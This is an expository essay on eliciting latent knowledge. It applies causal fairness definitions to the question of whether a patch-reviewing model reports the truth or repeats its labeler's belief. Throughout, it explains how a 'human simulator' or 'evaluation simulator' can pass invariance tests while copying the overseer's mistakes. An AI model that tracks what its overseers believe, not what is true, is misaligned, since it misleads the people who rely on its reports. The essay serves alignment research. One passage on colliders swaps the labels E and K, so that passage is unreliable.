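# Causal Fairness Definitions as Criteria for Answers That Do Not Depend on the Labeler's Belief

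## Truthful answers, answers that track the labeler, and the causal vocabulary

Causal fairness definitions are mathematical criteria for when a prediction about a person does not depend on some attribute of that person, such as sex or race. Researchers devised them for algorithms that help decide matters such as loans and parole. The mathematics is not specific to sex or race, so we can replace the attribute with the belief of a labeler, a person whose judgments serve as training data for an AI model. The labeler is sometimes wrong. A model that learns from her labels may learn to report what is true or what she believes, and the two kinds of model give the same answers wherever she is right. An exact definition of "the answer does not depend on the labeler's belief" would make the difference between them precise.

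Suppose a software engineer reviews patches, which are small changes to a program's code. She reads a test report for each patch and records whether the patch is correct or incorrect. Her company trains a language model on these verdicts so that it can review patches too. The model receives the code, the same test report, and any comment the engineer has left in the request, such as "looks fine to me". One patch passes every test but crashes on an input that no test covers. The engineer believes the patch is correct, but the model has detected signs of the bug in the code. The model can answer truthfully that the patch is incorrect, or it can answer that the patch is correct, as the engineer would.

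### Two models that fit the same labels

The names for these two behaviours come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which uses the example of a camera trained on a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions about what the system has worked out. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture stays the same. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly, but a human watching the screen sees nothing wrong. A *direct translator* is a reporter that translates the system's own representation of the world into human terms, so it answers that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* is a reporter that infers what the human would conclude from the picture alone, so it answers that the diamond is safe. The problem of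 eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to find a training method that produces the direct translator. In the patch example, the direct translator reports the bug and the human simulator approves the patch.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a pair of worlds that produce the same camera picture, though the diamond is there in only one. The direct translator's answers differ between the two worlds, while the human simulator's do not. One family of proposals therefore rewarded reporters for varying their answers, but a reporter can earn this reward by choosing at random among the worlds that fit the picture. The fairness definitions rely on the opposite kind of pair, in which the patch stays the same and the engineer's belief changes. In this case, only the human simulator's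 answer changes. However, a model could also pass this test by calling every patch correct.

Training on the labels does not ensure that the model will be a direct translator rather than a human simulator. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a numerical penalty for departing from the labels. When the engineer judges a patch correctly, the truth and her belief coincide, so both kinds of model give the same answer and incur the same loss. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious which of the two training would find. When she judges a patch wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces her mistake and the direct translator does not. Since a human produced the labels, simulating her is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

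They nonetheless treat labeling errors as secondary, arguing that perfect labels would still leave the tie, and that a training method with a built-in preference for the direct translator could tolerate a small number of errors. How small depends on how much data the method needs. If 10,000 examples suffice, they reckon an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable, but most human reviewers make errors far more often than that.

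Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, discuss a case nearly the same as the patch example, in which a model learns to classify code from an engineer's labels and then encounters code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the model finds most probable given its information. A direct translator is therefore honest, but it is truthful only as far as its evidence is good. They call its rival an "evaluation simulator", because whatever checks the answers need not be a person, and they prove that no training strategy based on behaviour alone can exclude it with certainty.

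Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a network can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, could usually recover the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially from the middle layers. Because the researchers deliberately introduced the errors, the result shows that such a split is possible but not how often ordinary training produces one.

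### The numbers of the example

Suppose half of all patches are correct. The engineer's belief is right 80% of the time and the model's own evidence is right 90% of the time, for correct and faulty patches alike. Their errors are independent given the true answer, so within each group of patches, a mistake by the engineer doesn't change the chance that the model's evidence is wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the share of patches in each of four cases.

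| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's evidence right | 72% | 18% |
| Model's evidence wrong | 8% | 2% |

The engineer's opinion and the model's evidence conflict on 26% of patches, and on those the model's evidence is right about 69% of the time (18 out of 26). A model that weighed both sources sensibly would therefore follow its own evidence in every conflict, but with less confidence than it would have without the engineer's opinion.

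With these figures, the labels favour a model that repeats the engineer's opinion over one that reports its own evidence. If her comment always reveals her opinion, the first model matches 100% of the labels and is right about 80% of the patches. The second is right about 90% of the patches but matches only 74% of the labels. Even an infallible model would match just 80%. Removing every mislabeled patch does not close the gap. On the patches that remain, the copying model still scores 100% and the model that reports its own evidence scores 90%, because its honest answer is wrong on the 8% of all patches where the engineer saw something it missed. The tie that Christiano and colleagues describe is therefore a favourable case for the direct translator, and it holds if the translator knows the truth wherever the labeler does.

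### The graph and its equations

Seven variables describe a single review:

- Y, the true answer: whether the patch is correct
- E, the shared evidence: the test report
- M, the model's private evidence: the signs of a bug it finds in the code
- K, the engineer's private evidence: say, what happened when she tried the patch on her own machine
- B, her belief about the patch
- S, her stated belief: the comment in the prompt
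- A, the model's answer

A causal graph connects such variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects. Here Y causes E, M and K, since a faulty patch tends to fail tests and leave traces that inspection can find. E and K cause B, and B causes S. The model computes A from E, M and S. The missing arrows are also assumptions. There is no arrow from B to Y, because believing that a patch works does not make it work, or from K to A, because the model has no access to the engineer's machine.

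E and K are the *parents* of B, while S and A are among its *descendants*, the variables reachable from B by following arrows forward. S is a *mediator* between B and A, meaning that it carries B's effect to A. It is the only mediator between them in this graph, so without the comment the engineer's belief has no causal path to the answer.

An arrow does not specify how a cause acts. For that one needs structural equations, one for each variable:

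- Y = U_Y
- E = f_E(Y, U_E)
- M = f_M(Y, U_M)
- K = f_K(Y, U_K)
- B = f_B(E, K, U_B)
- S = f_S(B, U_S)
- A = f_A(E, M, S)

The U terms are *background variables*, which stand for everything outside the graph that affects the variables in it, such as which inputs the tests covered (U_E) or how tired the engineer was (U_B). The example treats them as independent of one another. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) defines a structural causal model as the observed variables, the background variables and the functions together. In the patch example, f_M returns the true answer for 90% of the values of U_M and the wrong one for the rest. The last function, f_A, is the trained model, which needs no background variable as long as its output involves no random sampling.

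### Intervening on a belief

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an *intervention* on a variable overrides that variable's equation and leaves all the others unchanged. An intervention on B might, for instance, replace B = f_B(E, K, U_B) with B = correct, usually written do(B = correct). The engineer then believes that the patch is correct whatever the tests showed, as though someone had planted the belief in her head.

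Intervening on the labeler's belief differs from observing it. The model that reports its own evidence and ignores her belief answers "correct" for 74% of the patches she believes correct and 26% of those she believes faulty. Under both do(B = correct) and do(B = incorrect), it answers "correct" for 50% of patches. The whole 48-point gap comes from Y, which influences both her belief and the model's evidence, though someone who saw only the observed percentages might suspect the model of deferring to her. Y is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. The test report is a second confounder for any model that reads it.

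A *counterfactual* concerns one particular past case. Suppose the tests passed, the model's evidence pointed to a bug, the engineer wrote "looks fine to me", and the model answered "correct". The counterfactual question is whether the model would have given the same answer had she believed the patch faulty. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes the standard calculation, which has three steps. The first infers from what happened which values the background variables may have had (abduction). The second replaces the equation for her belief, B, with B = incorrect (action). The third recomputes everything downstream (prediction). The patch, the test report and the model's evidence stay the same because none of them is a descendant of B. Her comment changes to something like "this looks broken", and the model runs again on the new prompt. If it now answers "incorrect",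 its first answer depended on her belief.

Checking only whether interventions change the answers on average is not enough, because the average can stay the same even when every answer depends on the belief. Suppose a model answers "correct" exactly when the engineer's comment agrees with the model's own evidence, and that evidence looks good for half of the patches. The model says "correct" for that half under do(B = correct) and for the other half under do(B = incorrect). The average effect of her belief is zero, yet a different belief would have reversed the answer for every patch. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite a bet on a coin flip with the same structure. Guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won by guessing tails.

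Counterfactual claims usually rest on assumptions that no data can test. Nobody observes the same case both with and without the change, so even a randomized experiment cannot reveal the joint distribution of the two outcomes, as Wang and colleagues point out. The patch example partly avoids this problem, because one can run a model twice on the same patch with different comments and compare the answers. One cannot do this with the engineer, so the engineer's equation f_B remains an assumption.

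### Independence, and how conditioning can mislead

Experiments are not always available, so much of the work on fairness looks for signs of causal structure in recorded data. The basic notion is *conditional independence*. A is independent of B given Y, written A ⫫ B | Y, if B provides no further information about A once Y is known. The model that reports its own evidence satisfies this. Among correct patches, it answers "correct" 90% of the time, whether or not the engineer agrees. The copying model fails as badly as possible, since among correct patches it answers "correct" exactly when the engineer believes the patch is correct. A model that reads the test report will generally fail too, even if it ignores the engineer, because E influences both A and B. For such a model, one has to hold E fixed along with Y.

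The graph determines which independences to expect. By the Markov condition, as Kaddour and colleagues state it, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For B, this means that someone who already knew the test report and everything the engineer saw privately would learn nothing more about the patch from her opinion. The model does not have access to K, so her opinion can be useful to it.

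Holding more variables fixed is not always safer. B is a *collider* on the path from E to K, a variable into which two arrows run. Among correct patches, the test report (K) carries no information about what happened on the engineer's machine (E). Selecting only the correct patches that she rejected creates an association between the two, because if the tests passed on one of these, something on her machine probably put her off. Selecting on her comment has the same effect, because conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path, a rule given in *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an introduction to graphical models.

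### Why a fairness criterion suits belief

Researchers working on fair prediction wanted, for example, a loan decision that would have been the same had the applicant's sex been different. Deleting sex from the file does not achieve this, as Loftus and colleagues explain, because other details carry the same information: an address can predict race, and word choice can reveal gender. Comparing rates is not enough either. In 1973 Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, because more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Whether that is unfair depends on which causal route from sex to admission one objects to, and the percentages cannot settle it. Researchers therefore turned to causal criteria. The best known, counterfactual fairness, compares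 the prediction a person received with the one the same person would have received with a different attribute. The labeler's belief raises the same difficulties. If the engineer's comment is deleted, the model can still guess from the test report what she thinks. Measuring how often the model's answer agrees with her belief is not enough either, since a model that ignores her scores 74%. Some routes from her belief to the answer also look legitimate, since she may have seen something the model did not. The analogy is imperfect in one respect that affects everything built on it. Creditworthiness does not cause an applicant's sex, but the correctness of a patch does cause, through the evidence, what the engineer believes about it.

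## What counts as the labeler's belief in a causal model

To test whether a model's answer depends on the engineer's belief, we must choose which variable to change. In the graph of the patch review, the variable B represents what she thinks. But someone who complains that a model "just tells the engineer what she believes" may mean that the answer depends on what she wrote, what the model predicts she thinks, how she generally judges patches, or the verdicts in the training data. These are different variables, and changing them has different effects on the answer.

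### Five targets of intervention

| Target | Intervention | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Her state of mind (B) | She believes the patch faulty instead of correct, while the patch and its test report stay the same | Nobody directly, though others can persuade or mislead her |
| Her stated belief (S) | "Looks fine to me" becomes "this looks broken" | Anyone who can edit the prompt |
| The model's predicted belief | The model's internal estimate changes from "she will approve" to "she will reject" | Researchers with access to the network's activations, if they can find the estimate |
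| Her rule for judging patches (f_B) | She stops approving every patch that passes its tests | Her employer, by retraining her, replacing her or giving her better tools |
| The training labels | Some recorded verdicts change from "correct" to "incorrect" | The developers, who then have to train the model again |

The engineer's comment or label may not match what she believes. She may write "looks fine to me" out of politeness about a patch she doubts, or she may click the wrong button.

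An intervention on B has a clear meaning even though nobody can perform it directly. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* describes an old objection to theories that define causes as things people can manipulate, namely that such theories depend on someone being able to do the manipulating. Philosophers proposed *interventionism* in response. It defines causes by what would happen if a variable were changed in a way that could affect the outcome only through that variable, whether or not anyone could make the change.

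The intervention do(B = correct) fixes the engineer's opinion about one patch, while a new rule changes how her opinions depend on the evidence. Friedl and colleagues use a definition that covers both, in which an intervention replaces the conditional distribution of a variable given its parents, and the new distribution may have different parents. For example, if the engineer receives a tool that searches for crashing inputs, her rule gains a new source of evidence. Fixing her belief at "correct" is the extreme case, in which the new distribution does not depend on any evidence.

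Changes to the rule or the labels usually affect the answer through training. The model f_A was trained on past labels, which came from the engineer's beliefs about earlier patches. So her earlier beliefs are causes of today's answer, even if her belief about today's patch is not.

### Why changing her belief does not expose a human simulator

This last point is a serious problem for any test that intervenes on B. The argument below is a deduction from the definitions, not a published finding.

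If the prompt contains no comment, the simplest human simulator predicts the labeler's belief from the test report E and answers with that prediction, so A = g(E). It learned g from earlier patches and her verdicts on them. If we intervene on her belief about the current patch, E and g(E) don't change, because the test report is a cause of her belief and not an effect of it. The model therefore gives the same answer, as it would if she had never opened the patch.

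The simulator therefore passes the test without being truthful. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a predictor satisfies its criterion if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The code, the test report and the signs of a bug are not descendants of B, so any function of them passes, including a direct translator, a human simulator, and a model that approves patches with an even number of lines.

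Suppose the engineer simply follows the test report, so that the human simulator reproduces all her verdicts. Reversing her belief changes neither the simulator's answers nor the direct translator's, so doing so does not distinguish the two. Yet by the earlier figures, the simulator is wrong on every patch she misjudges, while the direct translator is wrong on only one in ten of them.

In the patch review, the simulator's answers closely match the engineer's beliefs because the two share causes. Neither causes the other, so the graph should have no arrow from B to A. The engineer's belief comes from E and K, while the simulator's prediction of it comes from E and perhaps M. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn against assuming that a prediction has the same causal graph as the thing it predicts. In their example, a basketball player's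 gender affects height, height affects position, and position affects points scored. A regression that predicts points from all three variables uses gender directly, though gender has no direct effect on points.

All this assumes she has left no comment. If she has, a capable simulator will use it, since it is the best available evidence of her opinion. Changing B would then change S, and S would change the answer. Stripping comments from prompts therefore guarantees that a human simulator passes, even though removing them seems like a sensible precaution against deference.

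### Interventions that can expose it

Editing the engineer's comment, as many prompt experiments do, detects a simulator that relies on the comment but misses one that predicts her opinion from the test report alone. It can also wrongly flag an honest model, which may use the comment as evidence because it may reflect something she saw on her own machine.

The most direct test is to change the predicted belief. A human simulator's answer is its predicted belief, so changing that belief reverses the answer. A direct translator may also predict what the labeler believes, perhaps to decide how to explain the bug to her, but its verdict on the patch does not use the prediction. The predicted belief is hard to find inside the network. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI system's beliefs may be uninterpretable, which would leave its developers without direct access to them. Only patches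 the labeler misjudges can distinguish an internal state that tracks her belief from one that tracks the truth, and someone else has to identify those patches. Training methods that penalise reliance on predicted belief have the same problem.

Changing the labeler's rule can also expose the simulator. An experimenter can train two copies of the model on the same patches, with labels from two different engineers. One engineer approves every patch that passes its tests. The other does the same, except that she rejects any patch to date-handling code because she has had bad experiences with it. Given a sound date-handling patch that passes its tests, two human simulators will disagree, while two direct translators with good evidence will both approve it. A simpler version trains only one model and names the reviewer in the prompt. Changing the name changes the rule the model infers, and therefore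 the belief it predicts for the reviewer, so nobody has to locate that belief in the network. The experimenter should assign reviewers at random, because if the company sends risky patches to its strictest engineer, her name is evidence about the patch. Neither version detects mistakes that the engineers share. If both engineers overlook the same kind of bug, both simulators will approve a patch that contains it, and their agreement will look like honesty.

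Developers can edit labels exactly, but the result depends on which errors they introduce. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from learnable ones. If the developers reverse a random tenth of the labels, an evaluation simulator cannot predict which ones, so its best answers stay the same. If they mark every faulty patch by one programmer as correct, a model can learn the pattern and lower its loss by approving his bugs. Friedl and colleagues prove, under certain technical conditions, that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent behaves optimally, as measured by the training objective, under every change in its environment. Corrupting the labels may therefore create the simulator that the test was meant to find. The retrained model's behaviour is evidence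 about the training method, but only weak evidence about a model already trained on ordinary labels.

The developers also cannot correct all the engineer's mistakes. Their feedback cannot depend directly on facts they do not observe, so they can correct a label only where someone knows better than the engineer did.

### How belief differs from sex and race

The simulator passes easily because belief differs from the attributes for which Kusner and colleagues designed their criterion. In their car insurance example, drivers of a certain race are more likely to prefer red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars fails the criterion even if it never looks at anyone's race, because some customers would have chosen a different colour had their race been different. Car colour is a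 *proxy* for race, meaning a variable that carries information about it. It is also an effect of race, whereas the test report is a proxy for the engineer's belief and a cause of it. The criterion therefore misses hidden reliance on belief, even though it catches hidden reliance on race.

The criterion is also much harder to satisfy for race. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 law students without any dependence on race or sex. They believed that both attributes influenced school grades and entrance-exam scores, so a fair predictor could not safely use any observed feature. They had to infer unobserved quantities, such as a student's underlying knowledge, and the root-mean-square error of their predictions rose from 0.873 to 0.929. Stronger assumptions reduced it to 0.918. In the patch review, everything except the comment is a non-descendant of B, and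 when there is no comment, a human simulator can pass without losing any accuracy on the labels.

Researchers usually draw causal graphs in which sex and race have no causes. When either does have a cause, Kusner and colleagues recommend protecting the cause too. If race is a protected attribute, for instance, the mother's race should also be one. The same change would rule out the human simulator, since the test report would become a protected attribute. But the causes of the engineer's belief also include Y, the correctness of the patch. Protecting Y would require the model to give the same answer whether the patch was correct or faulty, which no truthful model with useful evidence can do.

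One advantage of belief over race is that experimenters can change it. Nobody can assign applicants a race at random, but a company could show half its engineers a doctored test report while giving the model the genuine one. Hiring studies come closest to randomising race when they randomise the names on job applications. Kusner and colleagues interpret this as an intervention on one aspect of race, the race that an employer perceives. Editing the engineer's comment is like changing the name on an application, because it changes the information the model has about her belief without changing the belief itself.

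### Whether a counterfactual about belief is well defined

Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened had a person's race been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that Nora, who is Latina, would not have been refused admission had she not been Latina. They argue that evaluating this claim requires an account of what race is, and that the main accounts fit the claim badly. They regard the biological account, under which one could imagine changing only Nora's race, as scientifically outdated. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and they keep the concept in order to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary race apart from that purpose. They also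 reject using perceived race instead, because people disagree about what that is too.

Most of this argument does not carry over to belief. The engineer could change her opinion of one patch and still be the same person in any sense that matters. Her rule for judging patches is a less clear case, because it may reflect twenty years of experience, and an engineer with a very different rule would be a rather different engineer.

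Their other argument carries over better. Evaluating a counterfactual means comparing the actual situation with similar ones, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that similarity is vague. The engineer might have thought the patch faulty because she read the same test report more sceptically, or because the report showed a failure. The human simulator's answer stays the same in the first case and may change in the second. The structural equations select the first case by stipulation, since an intervention on B leaves E unchanged. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to separate the influence of her opinion from that of the evidence behind it, but it also lets the human simulator pass.

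"She believes the patch is faulty" is also ambiguous in another way. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives a similar example from medicine. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which contributes to it. The same total can therefore have different effects on the heart, and an instruction to raise it is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind. Likewise, the engineer might believe that the patch crashes, that it opens a security hole, or that it solves the wrong problem. Each belief would lead her to write a different comment, and the model might accept one and dismiss another. A variable with only two values also does not distinguish a hunch from a firm conviction. One can manage these problems by specifying the belief in more detail, but a test that leaves the details open has no single correct result.

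### Interventions that change several mental states at once

Even with a precise definition, an experimenter may be unable to change only the belief. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that interventions on mental states are typically "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables besides the intended one. Experimenters cannot alter a thought directly, so they use instructions and other stimuli. They also measure thoughts only through behaviour or what people report, which makes it hard to check what else has changed.

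Their main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people first resist the temptation to eat cookies and then attempt a difficult puzzle. If they do badly, they may have used up their self-control, but resisting the cookies may also have annoyed them or reduced their motivation. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, adds that such interventions are usually "soft", meaning they influence a variable without fully determining its value. He also argues that findings about a population do not allow conclusions about individuals, whereas a counterfactual about the engineer and one patch concerns an individual case.

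Suppose a manager tells the engineer that a colleague saw the patch crash. The engineer will probably come to believe the patch is faulty, but she may also lose trust in its author, reread the test report, and write a curt comment. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be her tone rather than her belief.

A perfectly precise, or surgical, intervention would also be strange because it would cut the engineer's belief in the patch example off from her evidence, and competent engineers base their opinions on evidence. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses John Campbell's claim that interventionism needs amending before it can apply to psychology, because interventionism requires interventions to be surgical.

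Defenders of interventionism reply that psychology relies on such counterfactuals anyway. Rescorla (2018) argues in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that psychologists explain behaviour by describing how it would have differed if an intervention had changed a person's mental states. Eronen and Bringmann themselves accept that one can sometimes learn what an intervention would do without performing it.

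Some experiments also appear to target beliefs quite narrowly. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, cites misinformation studies in which, for example, participants watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, later hear that the hat was red, and then report a red hat. He argues that with random assignment and large enough groups, the misinformation probably changed their reports. This is good evidence that beliefs can cause behaviour. It is weaker evidence that only the belief about the hat changed, since some participants might say "red" to avoid contradicting the experimenter.

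The objection matters less for a trained model than it does in psychology. The engineer's state of mind can affect the model's answer only through her comment, which is recorded in full. An experimenter can change only the comment's claim and keep its tone and length the same. Eronen and Bringmann exempt external stimuli from their argument, and the comment is an external stimulus to the model. But such an experiment measures the effect of S, and measuring the effect of B also requires knowing what the engineer would have written if she had believed something else.

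The objection is stronger against her rule. An engineer who learns to distrust test reports may also work more slowly or reject more patches of every kind, which would change her labels in ways nobody intended.

Predicted belief is different again, because researchers can read and edit a network's activations directly. These edits can still be fat-handed, meaning they change more than their target. If editing the model's estimate of the labeler's belief also shifts its estimate of whether the patch is correct, a direct translator will change its answer and look like a human simulator.

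## Counterfactual fairness applied to belief

Counterfactual fairness gives an exact meaning to the claim that a model's answer does not depend on what the engineer believes about a patch. Kusner and colleagues define it for a predictor Ŷ, a protected attribute, and a person's other recorded features X. They call the attribute A, but A already stands for the model's answer, so Z takes its place below. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute z,

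P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z') = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every prediction y and every value z' that the attribute could take. Ŷ(z') is the prediction the person would have received if an intervention had set the attribute to z'. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual attribute is z. The probabilities reflect what we don't know about the background variables.

With the engineer's belief as the protected variable, the equation becomes

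P(A(b) = a | E = e, M = m, S = s, B = b) = P(A(b') = a | E = e, M = m, S = s, B = b).

A model that satisfies this for every answer, every pair of beliefs and every review has *total-effect invariance*, meaning that her belief does not affect the answer by any causal path. Her actual comment, s, appears on both sides only as evidence about the background variables. On the right-hand side, she has a different belief, and her comment changes to match.

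Suppose the labeler comments on a patch exactly when she has time, and the model repeats her opinion if she gives one and otherwise approves the patch. If she left no comment, she had no time, so a different belief would have changed nothing. If she wrote "looks fine to me", a different belief would have led her to write "this looks broken" and reversed the model's answer. The model fails, because counterfactual fairness must hold for every review. If she instead comments only on patches she believes are faulty, her silence also depends on her belief, so the model fails on the patches without comments too.

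An auditor cannot check the equation by comparing two reviews with the same comment and different beliefs. Kusner and colleagues distinguish the counterfactual from such comparisons, which involve different individuals with different background variables. Suppose two engineers both write "needs another look", one because she is cautious about a patch she likes, the other because he is polite about a patch he dislikes. A model that relies entirely on comments gives both reviews the same output, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that belief has no effect.

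### Three levels of assumptions

Any function of non-descendants of the labeler's belief satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing the belief leaves them unchanged. Kusner and colleagues use this lemma to build predictors under three levels of assumptions.

Level 1 uses only observed non-descendants. The developers need to know the rough causal order of the variables, but they need no equations. In the patch example, the model would answer only from evidence logged before the engineer formed her opinion. The time of her comment would be the wrong cutoff, because she might have suspected a bug and ordered an extra test before commenting. That test would be an effect of her belief.

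At Level 2, the developers postulate unobserved causes and infer their likely values from everything on record. The unobserved cause was knowledge for the law students, and for the engineer it could be K, what happened on her own machine. If she rejects a patch, it probably crashed there, and the model could base its answer on that estimate. K is not a descendant of her belief, so a function of K itself would satisfy counterfactual fairness. But the model estimates K from her comment, and a different belief would have changed the comment and therefore the estimate. The problem is less serious for the law students, because Kusner and colleagues assume that knowledge is independent of race and sex, whereas K is a cause of the engineer's belief.

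Level 3 assumes exact equations, typically with an added error term for each variable. Kusner and colleagues regressed the students' school grades and test scores on race and sex and gave the predictor only the residuals, the part the regression did not explain. This kind of predictor requires data on the protected attribute so that its effect can be subtracted. In a linear version of their insurance example, a regression of accidents on car colour alone fails the criterion, while a regression on colour and race passes.

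The same subtraction could in principle recover the engineer's private evidence without her opinion. Suppose her comment has one line for each crash she saw, plus three lines of complaint if she believes the patch is faulty. A model that knows her belief can subtract the three lines and count the crashes. However, the developers have to estimate the three from past comments, and crashes also make her believe that patches are faulty. If the patches she believed faulty averaged two more crashes than the others, a regression on her belief will attribute five lines to the belief. Subtracting five makes the model count two crashes too few whenever she believes a patch is faulty, so its answer still depends on her belief, but in the opposite direction. A regression on race or sex usually avoids this error because race and sex usually have no causes in the graph.

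Level 1 is the safest choice for belief because most evidence about a patch exists before anyone reviews it, so it can't be a descendant of the labeler's belief. The law students' records, by contrast, contained no safe non-descendants.

### Equal answers and equal probabilities

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) developed a similar definition for testing text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should not change its rating when "Mexican food" becomes "Indian food". A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if its output would stay the same whichever value Z took. In symbols, f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) with probability one, where X(z) is the input that would have occurred had Z been z. For the engineer, this means that A(b) = A(b') with probability one.

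They also show that, at least when Z is discrete, a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect. This is useful for language models because they receive a prompt as one piece of text. The unaffected part includes the code but excludes the comment. It also excludes a request like "can you confirm this is fine?" if she would have phrased it differently with another belief.

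Equal answers are a stronger requirement than equal probabilities. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show the difference with two independent fair coin flips, Z and U, and an outcome Y = Z ⊕ U (exclusive-or), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Y has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever the value of Z, but for any fixed U, changing Z changes Y.

A model would behave this way if it flipped a hidden coin for each patch, repeating the engineer's opinion on heads and contradicting it on tails. It would call the patch correct with probability 50% under either belief, so it satisfies the distributional definition. But with the coin flip held fixed, a different belief would have reversed every answer. The model discussed earlier, which answers "correct" when the engineer's comment agrees with its own evidence, fails even the distributional definition.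 It approves 74% of the patches she believes correct, but would have approved only 26% of the same patches had she believed them faulty. The two rates differ because the model's evidence, unlike the coin, is related to the truth, and so is her belief.

Fawkes and Evans prove that distributional invariance guarantees equal answers only if the conditioning variables include the outcome. Suppose we record that the coin-flipping model answered "correct". Given that answer, the probability of "correct" is 100% under the labeler's actual belief and 0% under the other belief. Recording everything that determines the answer, including the coin, has the same effect. The definitions of Kusner and Veitch are therefore equivalent for a predictor that is a fixed function of recorded inputs.

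Language models often choose words at random from computed probabilities, so the distinction affects how to test them. A model that says "correct" 70% of the time regardless of the comment will give different answers in 42% of pairs of independent runs. Under the almost-sure definition, these would be failures. Kusner and colleagues consider a similar stricter version and decline to adopt it, partly because it is unclear whether independent random noise is unfair. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem but does not detect the hidden coin. Reusing the same random numbers for both prompts detects it without counting ordinary randomness as a failure.

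### Wrong answers that pass

Kusner and colleagues say that their definition does not depend on how good the predictor is. A model that calls every patch correct has perfect total-effect invariance even though it is wrong about half of them.

Copying a fixed expert is less obviously useless, and it can pass because invariance is always relative to a particular person's belief. Suppose a senior colleague reviews each patch before the engineer sees it, and the model repeats his verdict. Her belief does not affect his, so the model passes, even though its answer depends entirely on his belief. If he misses the same bugs as she does, the model will make the same mistakes as her without any influence from her. If they discuss the patch before he gives his verdict, the verdict becomes a descendant of her belief and the model fails.

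The table uses the earlier figures and assumes that the engineer always states her opinion and that the colleague is as accurate as she is.

| Model | Does her belief change its verdict? | Patches judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every patch correct | No | 50% |
| Repeats the colleague | No | 80% |
| Repeats the engineer | Yes | 80% |
| Reports its own evidence | No | 90% |
| Weighs its evidence and her comment | No, but it changes the stated probability | 90% |

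An invariant answer can still be false, and of two equally accurate models, one can be invariant while the other is not. The last model also shows that the result can depend on which output we test. When its evidence points to a bug, it reports a 97% probability that the patch is faulty if the labeler agrees and 69% if she disagrees. Both its verdict and its stated probability are sensible, but only the verdict is invariant, since it is "faulty" in both cases while the probability changes with her belief.

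An infallible model would satisfy counterfactual fairness, because the engineer's belief does not affect whether the patch is correct. A fallible model may be less accurate if its answer does not depend on her belief. If its own evidence were right 70% of the time, it would be right more often by following the engineer, who is right 80% of the time.

### When the labeler shapes every input

Suppose the engineer prepares all of the model's input. She writes a summary of the patch, chooses which test output to paste, and selects the relevant files. If her belief influences all three, every part of the input is a descendant of it.

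Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions counterfactually invariant to a variable are functions of its non-descendants. If every input is a descendant, only constant functions are invariant, so the engineer's model could satisfy the definition only by giving the same answer for every patch.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have no volume. In a discrete causal model, each variable responds to its causes through one of finitely many functions, chosen at random, so a list of probabilities describes the whole model. A given predictor is invariant only if these probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation. Unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, its solutions have no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. For any predictor that uses a descendant of Z, Fawkes and Evans construct a causal model in which changing Z changes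 the prediction, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere and the exceptions have no volume.

There are exceptions. In one of their examples, changing Z adds exactly 2 to X, and the only thing about X that affects the outcome is whether it is even. Likewise, if the engineer always pastes two extra log entries when she believes a patch is faulty, a model that checks only whether the number of entries is even will be invariant to her belief. The model is no longer invariant if she sometimes pastes three.

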